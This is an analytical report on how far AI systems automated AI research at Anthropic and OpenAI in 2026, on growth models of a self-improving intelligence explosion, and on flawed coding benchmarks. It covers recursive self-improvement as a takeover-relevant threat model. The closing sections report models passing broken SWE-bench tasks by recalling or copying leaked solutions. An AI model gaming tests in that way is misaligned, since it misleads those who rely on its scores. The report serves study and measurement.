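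The factor of 52 depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training. The comparison with a person on the same code is more useful because it shows that Claude is far better than a skilled researcher working for up to a day on a problem with a fixed goal and an exact score.

To test Claude's research judgement, Anthropic looked at sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments at which the researcher had gone off course for a while. Several Claude models were given only the work up to that moment and proposed a next step. Another Claude, with access to how the session ended, judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51 per cent of the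 comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64 per cent.

Anthropic deliberately chose moments at which the researcher's decision could be improved, so this result doesn't mean Mythos Preview has better judgement than the company's researchers. On 127 other moments, where the researcher had made a strong move, the models won only about 20 per cent of the time. If both figures are accurate, Mythos Preview would win more than half of all comparisons only if over two-thirds of researchers' decisions could be improved. The 13-point improvement between models is more informative, because they were tested on the same 129 moments. But each percentage has a margin of error of eight or nine points, so the true improvement could be much smaller or larger.

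Anthropic's broadest figure, published in September, is that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, as measured in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Leads" is level 4 on Epoch AI's scale, at which AI completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. Claude also contributes to much of the rest of the company's AI research and development.

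Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. They might credit Claude with a result that depended on a researcher's hint, and outsiders can't check how often this happened. The rise may also look more sudden than the underlying change. If many tasks were just below level 4 in February, a modest improvement in the model could have brought them all up to that level by August. The share also depends on whether tasks are weighted by hours, by importance or equally.

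### OpenAI's research intern

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't specify a success rate. In the months before the announcement, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. The system therefore probably needs considerable human guidance on a task of several days.

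OpenAI also reported that by mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that agents therefore run for a combined 24.8 hours for every eight hours a person works, with many running at once. This doesn't mean they do the work of three researchers, because an hour spent on a failed attempt counts as much as an hour that produces a discovery, and a fast agent may finish a useful job in minutes.

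The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day on agents, at the prices OpenAI charges its customers, and those at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, $600 a day comes to $150,000, although OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower.

Researchers were also running more experiments. The number per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI had much more computing power by then, which could explain part of the increase.

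How often researchers ask colleagues for help is a less direct measure, but it may be more convincing. OpenAI researchers used to ask other teams for technical help in an internal channel, and the number of posts there fell during 2026. OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the questions. Attendance also fell at the office hours that several teams held for researchers with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. These declines suggest that agents solve many of these problems well enough for researchers to stop asking colleagues, but they provide little evidence about whether agents can choose the experiments.

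### A research problem with a score

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety: whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The weaker model stands in for people, who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. If the stronger model copies its supervisor's mistakes, its extra ability is wasted.

Anthropic measured success as the share of a performance gap that a training method recovers:

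gap recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is how well the weak supervisor does on its own, and the ceiling is how well the strong model does when it trains on correct answers. If the floor is 60 per cent and the ceiling is 80 per cent, a method that brings the strong model to 70 per cent has recovered half of the gap.

Two researchers recovered about 23 per cent of the gap in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97 per cent over a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing. With the floor and ceiling in the example, those results would be scores of 64.6 and 79.4 per cent. The agents proposed and tested hypotheses, shared their findings with one another and designed every experiment themselves.

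This is the best public example of agents doing the design phase as well as building and running. The comparison is uneven, since two people working a normal week put in perhaps 80 hours, a tenth of the agents' total. But an employer would care more about the cost, and $18,000 for 800 hours is only $22.50 an hour.

The larger weakness is that the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, so Anthropic could not simply adopt the method. The agents clearly solved the problem as Anthropic had set it, but people had chosen that problem and written the scoring rubric. Agents can try many ideas and keep whatever raises the score, even if they don't understand why it works. A method found this way may depend on details of the test models.

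### Research questions without a score

Most research questions have no score to maximise. Researchers have to decide which explanations are worth testing and what evidence would settle the question, and sometimes they have to recognise that an approach has failed and start again. One way to test these skills is to submit AI-written papers to scientific conferences. But acceptance depends partly on luck, and an accepted paper doesn't show how many other AI-written papers the reviewers rejected.

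Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, instead used "shadow evaluations". They gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two AI papers that had not yet been published, so the agents could not have learned the answers in training or found them online. The agents had six days and $3,000 for each question. They did all the engineering and wrote up their results. The original authors, who had spent far longer on the same questions, reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. Another run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had a similar outcome.

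The researchers who did the original work are unusually well qualified to judge because they know which experiments yield nothing useful. But they already knew the answer they had reached, and they may favour their own way of answering the question. Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate, and both models now have successors.

Still, the result is consistent with the other evidence on judgement. When Kinniment and colleagues asked newer models to design evaluations of AI, METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In both tests, agents could do the technical work but had trouble deciding what was worth doing. The weak-to-strong agents avoided this difficulty because their scoring rubric already defined success.

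### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

A company can get faster at building AI even if its models never choose a research question. Measuring how much faster requires examining the models it produces. METR researchers did this at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026, with access outsiders rarely get. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, computing budgets, staff numbers and internal surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

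The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. If a company's models gain *b*₁ points a year before some date and *b*₂ points a year after it, the acceleration is *b*₂/*b*₁. METR used October 2025 as the dividing date and found a ratio of 1.9, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic's models gain about as many points in one year as they previously gained in two.

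METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it said the true multiple could easily be closer to 1.3 or 3. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the index alone gives anything from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on the analysis, and 1.4 when other companies' models are included. That last figure may be lower partly because Anthropic was catching up with rivals.

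The unreleased models are important to the argument because, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone who looked only at public models could claim that Mythos was a single jump and that progress had otherwise kept its old pace. Suppose an index normally rises 14 points a year and one model adds another 6. The index gains 20 points that year, about 1.4 times the usual amount, but only 14 the next. For the acceleration to last, later models must keep widening the gap with the old trend.

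Three internal Anthropic models provide evidence of this. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express reports that the company finished training them in July, August to September, and September to October. Including them raises the estimate from the 1.7 in Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 to METR's 1.9. The series is still short, and nobody outside the company can test the models.

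### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it, but Rodriguez argues in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that these can't explain how long it has lasted. METR estimates that AI use accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, with much uncertainty, and that other causes played a larger part in late 2025.

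If progress is twice as fast and AI supplies 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.8 times its old level. That is slightly less than the doubling in Anthropic's safety threshold. The estimate is too rough to show whether the company has crossed the threshold, and Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that it seemed to have done so already.

The 80 per cent figure is also the part of the report that outsiders can check least. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions, saying that the details are commercially sensitive and would help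 others go faster. In his statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

METR doesn't take payment from AI companies for its work, though they have given it access and tokens. It also contradicted its host, Anthropic, finding that the company's public risk report of August "overall understates the level of acceleration", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

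That public report said AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version stated this with less certainty. Its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said that an overall factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the models of 15 July had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold, though it agreed that the catastrophic risks from them were low.

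In September, Anthropic still did not report a sustained doubling. Its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. That estimate is consistent with METR's later figure, because 1.5 is the bottom of METR's confidence interval and the last of the three internal models was not finished until after mid-September. Much of the disagreement is about how to describe a number close to two with a wide margin of error on both sides.

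### Why individual gains shrink on the way to better models

Speed-up figures from the same year differ by more than a factor of 25:

| What gets faster or larger | Factor | Compared with | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small training program | 52 | The starting code | Timed test, April 2026 |
| Anthropic staff's work with the newest internal model | about 12 | Working without AI | Informal polls and interviews, October 2026 |
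| Code merged per Anthropic engineer | 8 | 2024 | Count, second quarter of 2026 |
| Anthropic researchers' output with Mythos Preview | 4 | Working without AI | Poll of 130 staff, March 2026 |
| Capability gains of Anthropic's models | 1.9 | Before October 2025 | Benchmark index, October 2026 |

The estimated gain from AI tends to shrink as the measure gets closer to finished progress, partly because people are poor judges of their own speed. Controlled studies have found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. METR considered the polls behind the twelvefold figure very weak evidence because staff answered them with little effort. METR (2026) had already criticised a survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, framing and coarse questions. Anthropic expects that the true gain in March was somewhat below fourfold.

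People also do different work when AI makes some tasks quicker. In a May 2026 survey by METR (2026), the median participant reported working three times as fast with AI tools, but said the value of their work had increased only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. A researcher with an agent might produce ten charts where one was enough, which counts as ten times the output but may not lead to a better decision.

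Even accurate individual gains do not add up to the same gain for the company, because some parts of the work don't speed up. If AI makes a share *f* of the work *s* times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

This is Amdahl's law, which engineers first used for computers. A twelvefold speedup on 55 per cent of the work makes the whole process twice as fast, so the polls and METR's estimate could both be right. Even if AI did that 55 per cent instantly, the whole process would be only 2.2 times as fast. Anthropic has already run into such a limit because its staff cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it. An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change.

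Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), however, reports METR's warning that the index may exaggerate real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to verify. A model might improve quickly on the index but much more slowly at choosing research questions, the ability that would let it do the remaining work. METR also thinks progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration.

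The measures therefore support the conclusion that AI does most of the building and much of the routine running at these two companies, enough to speed up model development noticeably, but they do not support a single percentage for how much of AI research AI does. Anthropic staff in contact with METR said the gains came mainly from AI assistance, with some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

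### Indicators of further automation

Changes in the deciding and designing phases would be much more informative than an increase in the share of code that AI writes. That share is already above 80 per cent at Anthropic, so a further increase would show little. A company could record who first proposed each research idea that ends up in a released model, and whether a person or an AI system decided to pursue it. If AI systems proposed and selected a quarter of these ideas, that would be stronger evidence than if they led a quarter of the tasks.

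Anthropic's test of next steps would be more useful if the company picked moments at random, had experienced researchers judge the proposals without knowing which came from a model, and reported how often following the model's proposal led to a better result. A model that won more than half of these comparisons would have better judgement than the researchers on everyday decisions, though perhaps not on which project to start.

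Shadow evaluations could provide similar evidence from outside the companies. With 30 unpublished questions instead of two, evaluators could estimate how often agents produce acceptable research. Reviewers should also receive papers by people who had the same time and budget, because a rejection might otherwise only show that six days is too short. They should not be told which papers came from agents.

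The clearest sign that AI is speeding up progress would be Anthropic's models staying on the steeper trend through 2027 while the company's computing and staff grow at their usual rates. Reviews at OpenAI and Google DeepMind that used the same index and included unreleased models would show whether the whole field has accelerated or one company has been catching up. Companies could also measure AI's contribution directly by giving their newest model to randomly chosen teams a month before the others, then comparing how many of each team's results they later adopt.

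Data on spending and working time would show changes that benchmarks miss. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, astrangeattractor describes proposals to track how researchers divide their time and how companies split their research budgets between capital, such as computers, and labour. Companies could restrict the most sensitive figures to governments or auditors. If a company's output kept rising while its researchers spent less time supervising agents, the agents would be taking over decisions as well as tasks. If researchers instead spent nearly all their time reviewing agents' work, human review would be limiting the pace of research.

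## Whether self-improvement would speed itself up

AI tools can make research faster without making it keep accelerating. If they double the pace of progress and the pace then holds steady, a company gets a large but limited gain. In an intelligence explosion, each improvement in AI makes the next one arrive sooner. The most detailed public calculation of 2026 found that this feedback was still too weak to cause one but was getting stronger. The calculation's inputs are too uncertain to rule out an explosion.

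The argument for an intelligence explosion has four premises:

1. AI systems can do the work of AI research.
2. More research effort produces better AI.
3. These gains outrun the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.
4. No other input, such as computing power, holds the process back.

If all four premises hold, better AI does more research, which produces still better AI, and progress keeps accelerating until one of the premises fails. I. J. Good assumed in 1965 that this would happen once a machine could design a better machine. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Yudkowsky asked a question Good had left open, how much ability a system gains by putting its existing ability back into research.

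Few people doubt that more research effort helps, and AI could supply much of it because a company can copy a model. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, estimates that the chips used to train a leading model could then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and many millions within a few years. Only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI. But the first systems able to do all the research may be slow. If a copy needs thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts.

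### A growth model of the loop

The usual way to study the loop is a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to AI. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, so that *A* doubles when the same result takes half the computing power, and let *R* be research effort. Leaving out a constant, the model works as follows:

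1. The speed at which software improves is *R*^λ × *A*^(1−β). The number λ is the return to effort, and β measures how fast ideas get harder to find as software improves.
2. Once AI does all the research, effort is proportional to *A*, because software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Replacing *R* with *A* gives a speed of *A*^(1+λ−β).
3. Dividing by *A* gives the growth rate, which is *A*^(λ−β).

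The growth rate rises as software improves if λ is larger than β, and falls if λ is smaller. The dividing line is therefore *r* = 1, where *r* = λ/β is the number of times software doubles whenever the total research effort so far doubles.

Suppose that β = 1 and that the first doubling takes six months. Each later doubling then takes 2^(1−*r*) times as long as the one before, which is about 13 per cent less time at *r* = 1.2 and 15 per cent more at *r* = 0.8:

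| Doubling of software efficiency | Months at *r* = 1.2 | Months at *r* = 1 | Months at *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Second | 5.2 | 6.0 | 6.9 |
| Third | 4.5 | 6.0 | 7.9 |
| Fourth | 4.0 | 6.0 | 9.1 |
| Fifth | 3.4 | 6.0 | 10.4 |
| Sixth | 3.0 | 6.0 | 12.0 |
| Total, for a 64-fold improvement | 26 | 36 | 52 |

The size of these changes depends on β as well as *r*. Forethought's examples in effect set λ to 1 instead. Each doubling then takes 11 per cent less time than the one before at *r* = 1.2, and 19 per cent more at *r* = 0.8.

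Taken literally, the column for *r* = 1.2 reaches infinitely good software after 46 months, which is impossible. Eth and Davidson expect *r* to fall towards zero as software approaches the physical limits of what a fixed set of chips can do. They see no reason why those limits should lie just above human ability, partly because companies will probably train AI systems with far more computation than a human brain uses as a person grows up. If they are right, software could improve enormously before progress slowed.

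Progress can also be fast for a while when *r* is below 1. In one of Forethought's examples, *r* is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about 30-fold in less than a year before progress becomes much slower. The speed of research when AI takes it over can therefore matter as much as *r*. In a later simulation for Forethought, Davidson and Thomas Houlden treat this initial speed-up as a separate quantity.

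### What past research suggests about r

Cunningham and colleagues cite studies finding that research effort in fields from agriculture to semiconductors has had to keep growing just to keep progress steady. A better variety of wheat can't do the research needed to develop the next one, so the wheat industry has to hire more scientists. AI research may be different because its product can do research, but whether that is enough for self-improvement to speed itself up depends on *r*.

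Researchers estimate *r* by comparing how fast algorithms improved with how fast research effort grew. Forethought collected the following figures. Those for the first five fields are Epoch AI's central estimates.

| Field | Estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a method for allocating limited resources) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 |
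| Solvers for certain logic puzzles | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |
| AI software, Eth and Davidson's best guess | 1 to 4 |
| AI software with no growth in computing power, their best guess | 0.5 to 2 |

Most of these figures are above 1, but they are weak evidence. The estimate for image recognition has a 90 per cent range from 0.8 to 2.4, so even in that field the data are consistent with either acceleration or slowdown. Nobody can observe research effort directly, so Epoch AI used the number of researchers in a field, which does not measure their ability. For algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson compared a typical improvement of 28 per cent a year with growth of about 7 per cent a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees. They advise treating that result with particular caution.

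The historical figures also come from years when computing power was growing quickly. If faster chips made many of the discoveries possible, the estimates credit researchers with progress they could not have made on the old machines. Ho and Whitfill make this objection in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), published by Epoch AI, and use growth figures from AI companies to show how much it could matter. In these figures, research computing grows about 3.7-fold a year, staff 2.3-fold and software efficiency 3-fold. If computing accounts for two-thirds of research effort and people for one-third, *r* is about 0.96, almost exactly on the dividing line. But if computing power stopped growing, extra AI researchers would add only to the one-third that labour contributes. *r* would then effectively be about 0.3, and the loop would die out quickly.

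### Tasks that still need people

AI doesn't yet do all the work of research, and a small remainder can hold up the rest. If AI makes 80 per cent of the work ten times as fast, Amdahl's law gives an overall speed-up of

1 / (0.2 + 0.8/10) ≈ 3.6

If AI leaves a fifth of the work to people, the work as a whole could go at most 5 times as fast, even if AI did its share instantly. In the 3.6-fold case, the people's fifth already takes up 71 per cent of the time.

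The usual reply is that the automated share won't stay at 80 per cent. At 95 per cent the ceiling on the speed-up is 20-fold, and at 99 per cent it is 100-fold. Eth and Davidson point out that researchers can also spend all their time on the tasks AI can't do. The objection is therefore strong as long as some necessary task can't be automated, but it no longer applies if all of them can be.

Cunningham and colleagues expect progress to be uneven, with "growth spurts" that end when AI has improved the parts it is good at. For example, if a program uses a chip at 50 per cent of its capacity, research can at most double how efficiently it uses the chip. They show that a similar limit applies to whole training methods. When a model needs two training procedures and AI improves only one, the other soon accounts for almost all the cost, and improving the first one further does little to help.

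Research judgement is the task most likely to remain hard to automate, because agents have so far been much better at running experiments than at choosing them. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that picks the low apples in a harvest, while people have to pick the rest. If the comparison is right, a new model should bring a burst of quick improvements and then a lull. Counting improvements during the burst would overstate how much research AI can do.

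Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities needed to make algorithms more efficient from the broad ones that are valuable elsewhere in the economy. Self-improvement requires only the narrow ones, so AI could improve faster and faster at programming, mathematics and other work that a computer can check, while improving slowly at most office work. The gap might not last, because a narrow system could discover something that helps with everything, such as a way for models to learn from very few examples.

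### Chips and researchers

An AI company tests ideas by running experiments, which take a lot of computing. Epoch AI estimated that 90 per cent of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments, and the rest to the final training of its models. A million AI researchers sharing the same chips would spend much of their time waiting to run experiments.

How much they could still achieve depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), combine research computing *K* and labour *L* into a single measure of effort. A standard way of writing it is

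effort = (γ*K*^ρ + (1 − γ)*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here γ is the weight of computing, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily labour replaces computing. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes *K*^γ × *L*^(1−γ). Suppose that γ is two-thirds and that AI increases research labour a thousandfold while the number of chips stays the same:

| σ | How well thinking replaces experiments | Increase in research effort |
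|---|---|---|
| 2 | Well | 126-fold |
| 1 | Moderately | 10-fold |
| 0.5 | Poorly | 1.5-fold |

In the bottom row, even an infinite number of researchers would raise research effort only 1.5-fold. The value of σ, which nobody knows, could therefore decide whether self-improvement would speed itself up. Whitfill and Wu tried to infer it from changes in the relative prices of computing and labour, but Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

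Eth and Davidson offer several reasons why scarce chips might not stop the loop. More efficient software lets the same chips run more experiments. Researchers can use small experiments to predict the results of large ones, as OpenAI did when it forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing. AI researchers could also find mistakes in an experiment before it ran and stop it as soon as the result was clear. Some improvements, such as better harnesses, need little computing.

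These replies are weaker if the experiments that matter have to grow along with the models. Cunningham and colleagues say it is unclear whether they do. They also cite research by Gundlach and colleagues, which found that the main stage of training improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If new methods help mainly at larger scales, a company with a fixed number of chips will soon run out of methods it can use. But researchers may have found methods of that kind because they expected to have more chips every year. With a fixed supply, they might have looked for different ones.

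To account for this problem, Eth and Davidson halve their estimate of *r*, from between 1 and 4 to between 0.5 and 2. Progress accelerates only if *r* is above 1, so under their estimate self-improvement may or may not speed itself up.

The supply of chips won't stay fixed. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) treats software as only one of the loops through which AI could speed up its own development. Better AI earns more money, which buys more chips. The world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. But building chips and power stations takes much longer than changing software, and it can run into political opposition. In the first three months of 2026, local resistance led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects.

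### The time each generation takes

In the growth model, AI researchers benefit from an improvement as soon as they discover it. In practice they may have to train a new model first, and for the most powerful systems the main stage of training takes months. If every generation took at least three months, there could be no more than four generations a year, however clever the researchers were.

Companies could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. In Eth and Davidson's example, if training became 30 times as efficient, a company could finish in a third of the time and still train a model with ten times as much effective computing. Post-training and changes to the harness can also improve a system without a complete new training run. Eth and Davidson conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it.

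Toby Ord is more sceptical about the most extreme outcomes. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), he argues that the time for one trip around the loop is pivotal but neglected. He shows that growth towards a vertical line, as in the 46-month example, is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. Growth can also be faster than exponential without ever becoming vertical. A loop with a minimum generation time could behave like this, because each generation might improve on the last by a larger factor while the number of generations per year stayed limited. That would still be an intelligence explosion in the sense of accelerating progress, but people would have at least some time between generations to test each model.

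### How strong the loop was in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the loop with the data available. They asked whether AI progress would keep accelerating if a company's staff and computing power stopped growing. In their model it does if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

- **The return to research.** They take this as about 1, because software efficiency and research effort both roughly tripled each year.
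- **The response of research to better AI.** This is how much research effort rises when models gain one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index.
- **The response of AI to better software.** They estimate this at about 6.5 from the relation between computing power and scores on the index.

The product exceeds 1 if a one-point gain in capability raises research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met this condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had raised its research productivity by more than about 15 per cent.

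The actual gain per point was probably smaller. The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. Anthropic's staff reported in a survey that AI had made them four times as productive. If all of that gain came over those 16 points, each point raised productivity by about 9 per cent. At 15 per cent a point, productivity would have risen more than ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues therefore conclude that the loops are "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration, though they appear to be strengthening.

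Ramez Naam argues that the shortfall is much larger and that the loop would need to be 5 to 10 times as strong. Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply a factor of only about 1.7, but they rest on the fourfold gain, which is very likely an overestimate. METR's survey of technical workers found that AI had raised the value of their work by 1.4 to 2 times. If the gain for AI researchers was closer to that, each point was worth only 2 to 4 per cent, and the loop would have to be about 3.5 to 7 times as strong. Naam's range then looks reasonable for the average over those 16 points, but it would be too pessimistic if most of the gain came with the last few.

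Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a way to estimate the response of research without relying on people's own sense of their productivity. Their method multiplies the share of research spending that goes on running AI by an exponent for the value of better models relative to more copies. Older studies imply an exponent between 0.15 and 0.3. Even at 0.3, running AI would have to take up about half of all research spending to reach the 15 per cent threshold, and at 0.15, spending the whole budget on it would fall just short. No company publishes this share, but OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the part of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, so the share may be rising fast from a very low level.

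Two members of the team, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, call the calculation "very loose" in a note for METR (2026). They find none of the evidence for bottlenecks overwhelming and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The most prominent warning came on 28 September 2026, when GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, published *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* Alan Chan wrote the paper with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and others including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, who signed in a personal capacity. They argue that automating AI research could compress years of progress into months or less. They also argue that preliminary evidence suggests the resulting feedback loop could overcome both diminishing returns and tasks that are hard to automate. But they accept, as the Greek technology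 publication InfoCom reported, that limited hardware, incomplete automation or diminishing returns could slow or prevent an explosion.

The paper forecasts that AI progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. According to 董, in *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, this assumes that returns stay close to historical estimates, which put *r* between about 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. The growth model with β = 1 and a first doubling of six months also gives 18 months for a tenfold speedup if *r* is 1.5. The speedup takes just under a year if *r* is 1.9 and about three and a half years if *r* is 1.2. If *r* is below 1, progress never becomes ten times as fast. The forecast is therefore reasonable if the historical estimates still apply after full automation, but Ho and Whitfill object that they may not.

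### Indicators that progress is feeding on itself

METR's finding that Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast as they had before October 2025 is compatible with either a faster but steady pace or a continuing acceleration. To tell which, evaluators would have to check whether the pace kept rising after it had doubled, and whether it rose faster than growth in staff and computing could explain. A strong self-improvement loop would show up quickly, because at *r* = 1.9 each doubling of software efficiency takes only a little over half as long as the one before. A weak loop would be much harder to detect. At *r* = 1.2, each doubling takes 13 per cent less time than the one before, and METR's margin of error is far too wide to reveal a change that small. If the first doubling takes six months, it takes 23 months for the doubling time to fall by half.

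A better early sign would be the gain in research productivity from each new model. A company could measure this by giving the model to randomly chosen teams before the rest. If AI had made research four times as fast but each new model raised productivity by only a few per cent, the speed-up would probably level off. If the gain per point on the index rose from one model to the next and passed 15 per cent, the loop would be close to sustaining itself.

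Similar experiments could show how much researchers depend on chips. Ho and Whitfill propose giving teams randomly assigned computing budgets. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper version, in which a company asks its research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling the researchers alone would achieve almost nothing, a million AI researchers would not achieve much either. A chip shortage would provide a natural test. If a company's computing power stayed flat for a year and its algorithms still improved faster than before, a software-driven explosion would become much more likely.

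Outsiders could follow most of this if companies published how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI. GovAI's paper recommends that governments require companies to report these figures, along with the pace of progress and the use of AI in important research decisions. A growing share for running AI would mean that companies found extra AI labour worth paying for. If companies instead put nearly all additional money into chips for experiments, that would show they had more ideas than they could test.

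## Where test scores and real ability part

Many indicators of the five milestones are test scores, which can misstate a model's ability. A score may be too high because the model has already seen the answers, or too low because the tests reject correct work or the harness discards what the model has learned. These errors can partly cancel out within one benchmark, so a plausible score doesn't show that the benchmark is sound.

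### Broken tasks and remembered answers

For about 18 months, SWE-bench Verified was a standard test of whether models can fix software bugs. Each of its 500 problems comes from a real bug in an open-source program. The model receives a description of the bug and the code from before it was fixed. It passes only if its change satisfies hidden tests and breaks nothing that worked before.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of these problems. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and 82 (59.4 per cent) had serious flaws. In 49 of the 82, the tests accepted only one way of writing the repair. For example, one test requires a function called "get_annotation", a name not given in the description, so a correct repair that uses any other name fails. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the description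 didn't mention.

OpenAI audited only problems that its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. Flawed problems are more common among those, so the 59.4 per cent doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4 per cent of all 500. A model that solved every other problem and none of these would score 83.6 per cent, and the best score at the time was 80.9 per cent. Flaws in the test therefore probably explain much of the models' apparent remaining weakness.

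Leaked answers had the opposite effect. The problems and their solutions are public, so models can encounter them in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which account for 6.2 points of its score. One of them required a setting that the description didn't ask for, and the model's reasoning shows that it had learned about the setting from the program's release notes. Google's Gemini 3 Flash could recite details of one repair, including the line numbers, when given only the problem's identification code.

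OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited it too. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 tasks for review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken (27.4 per cent of the benchmark), while engineers judged 249 broken (34.1 per cent). OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. A separate audit of the full set, described in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15 to 24 per cent.

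These figures imply that the top model passed many broken tasks. A score of 80.3 per cent means about 587 passes, but the engineers counted only 482 sound tasks, so at least 105 passes must have come from broken ones. Weak tests could explain about 69 of these, because the engineers thought the main problem with that many tasks was that the tests checked too little and let incomplete repairs through. For at least 36 others, the model must have guessed what the tests required or known the answer. It may have copied some solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models took solutions from the projects' own records of past changes.

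### Two harnesses for the same games

A benchmark without such faults can still give one model two very different scores. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 and 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 on the same day, using two different harnesses. These scores compare the number of actions the model took with a human baseline, and don't measure the share of games solved. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among people who completed it.

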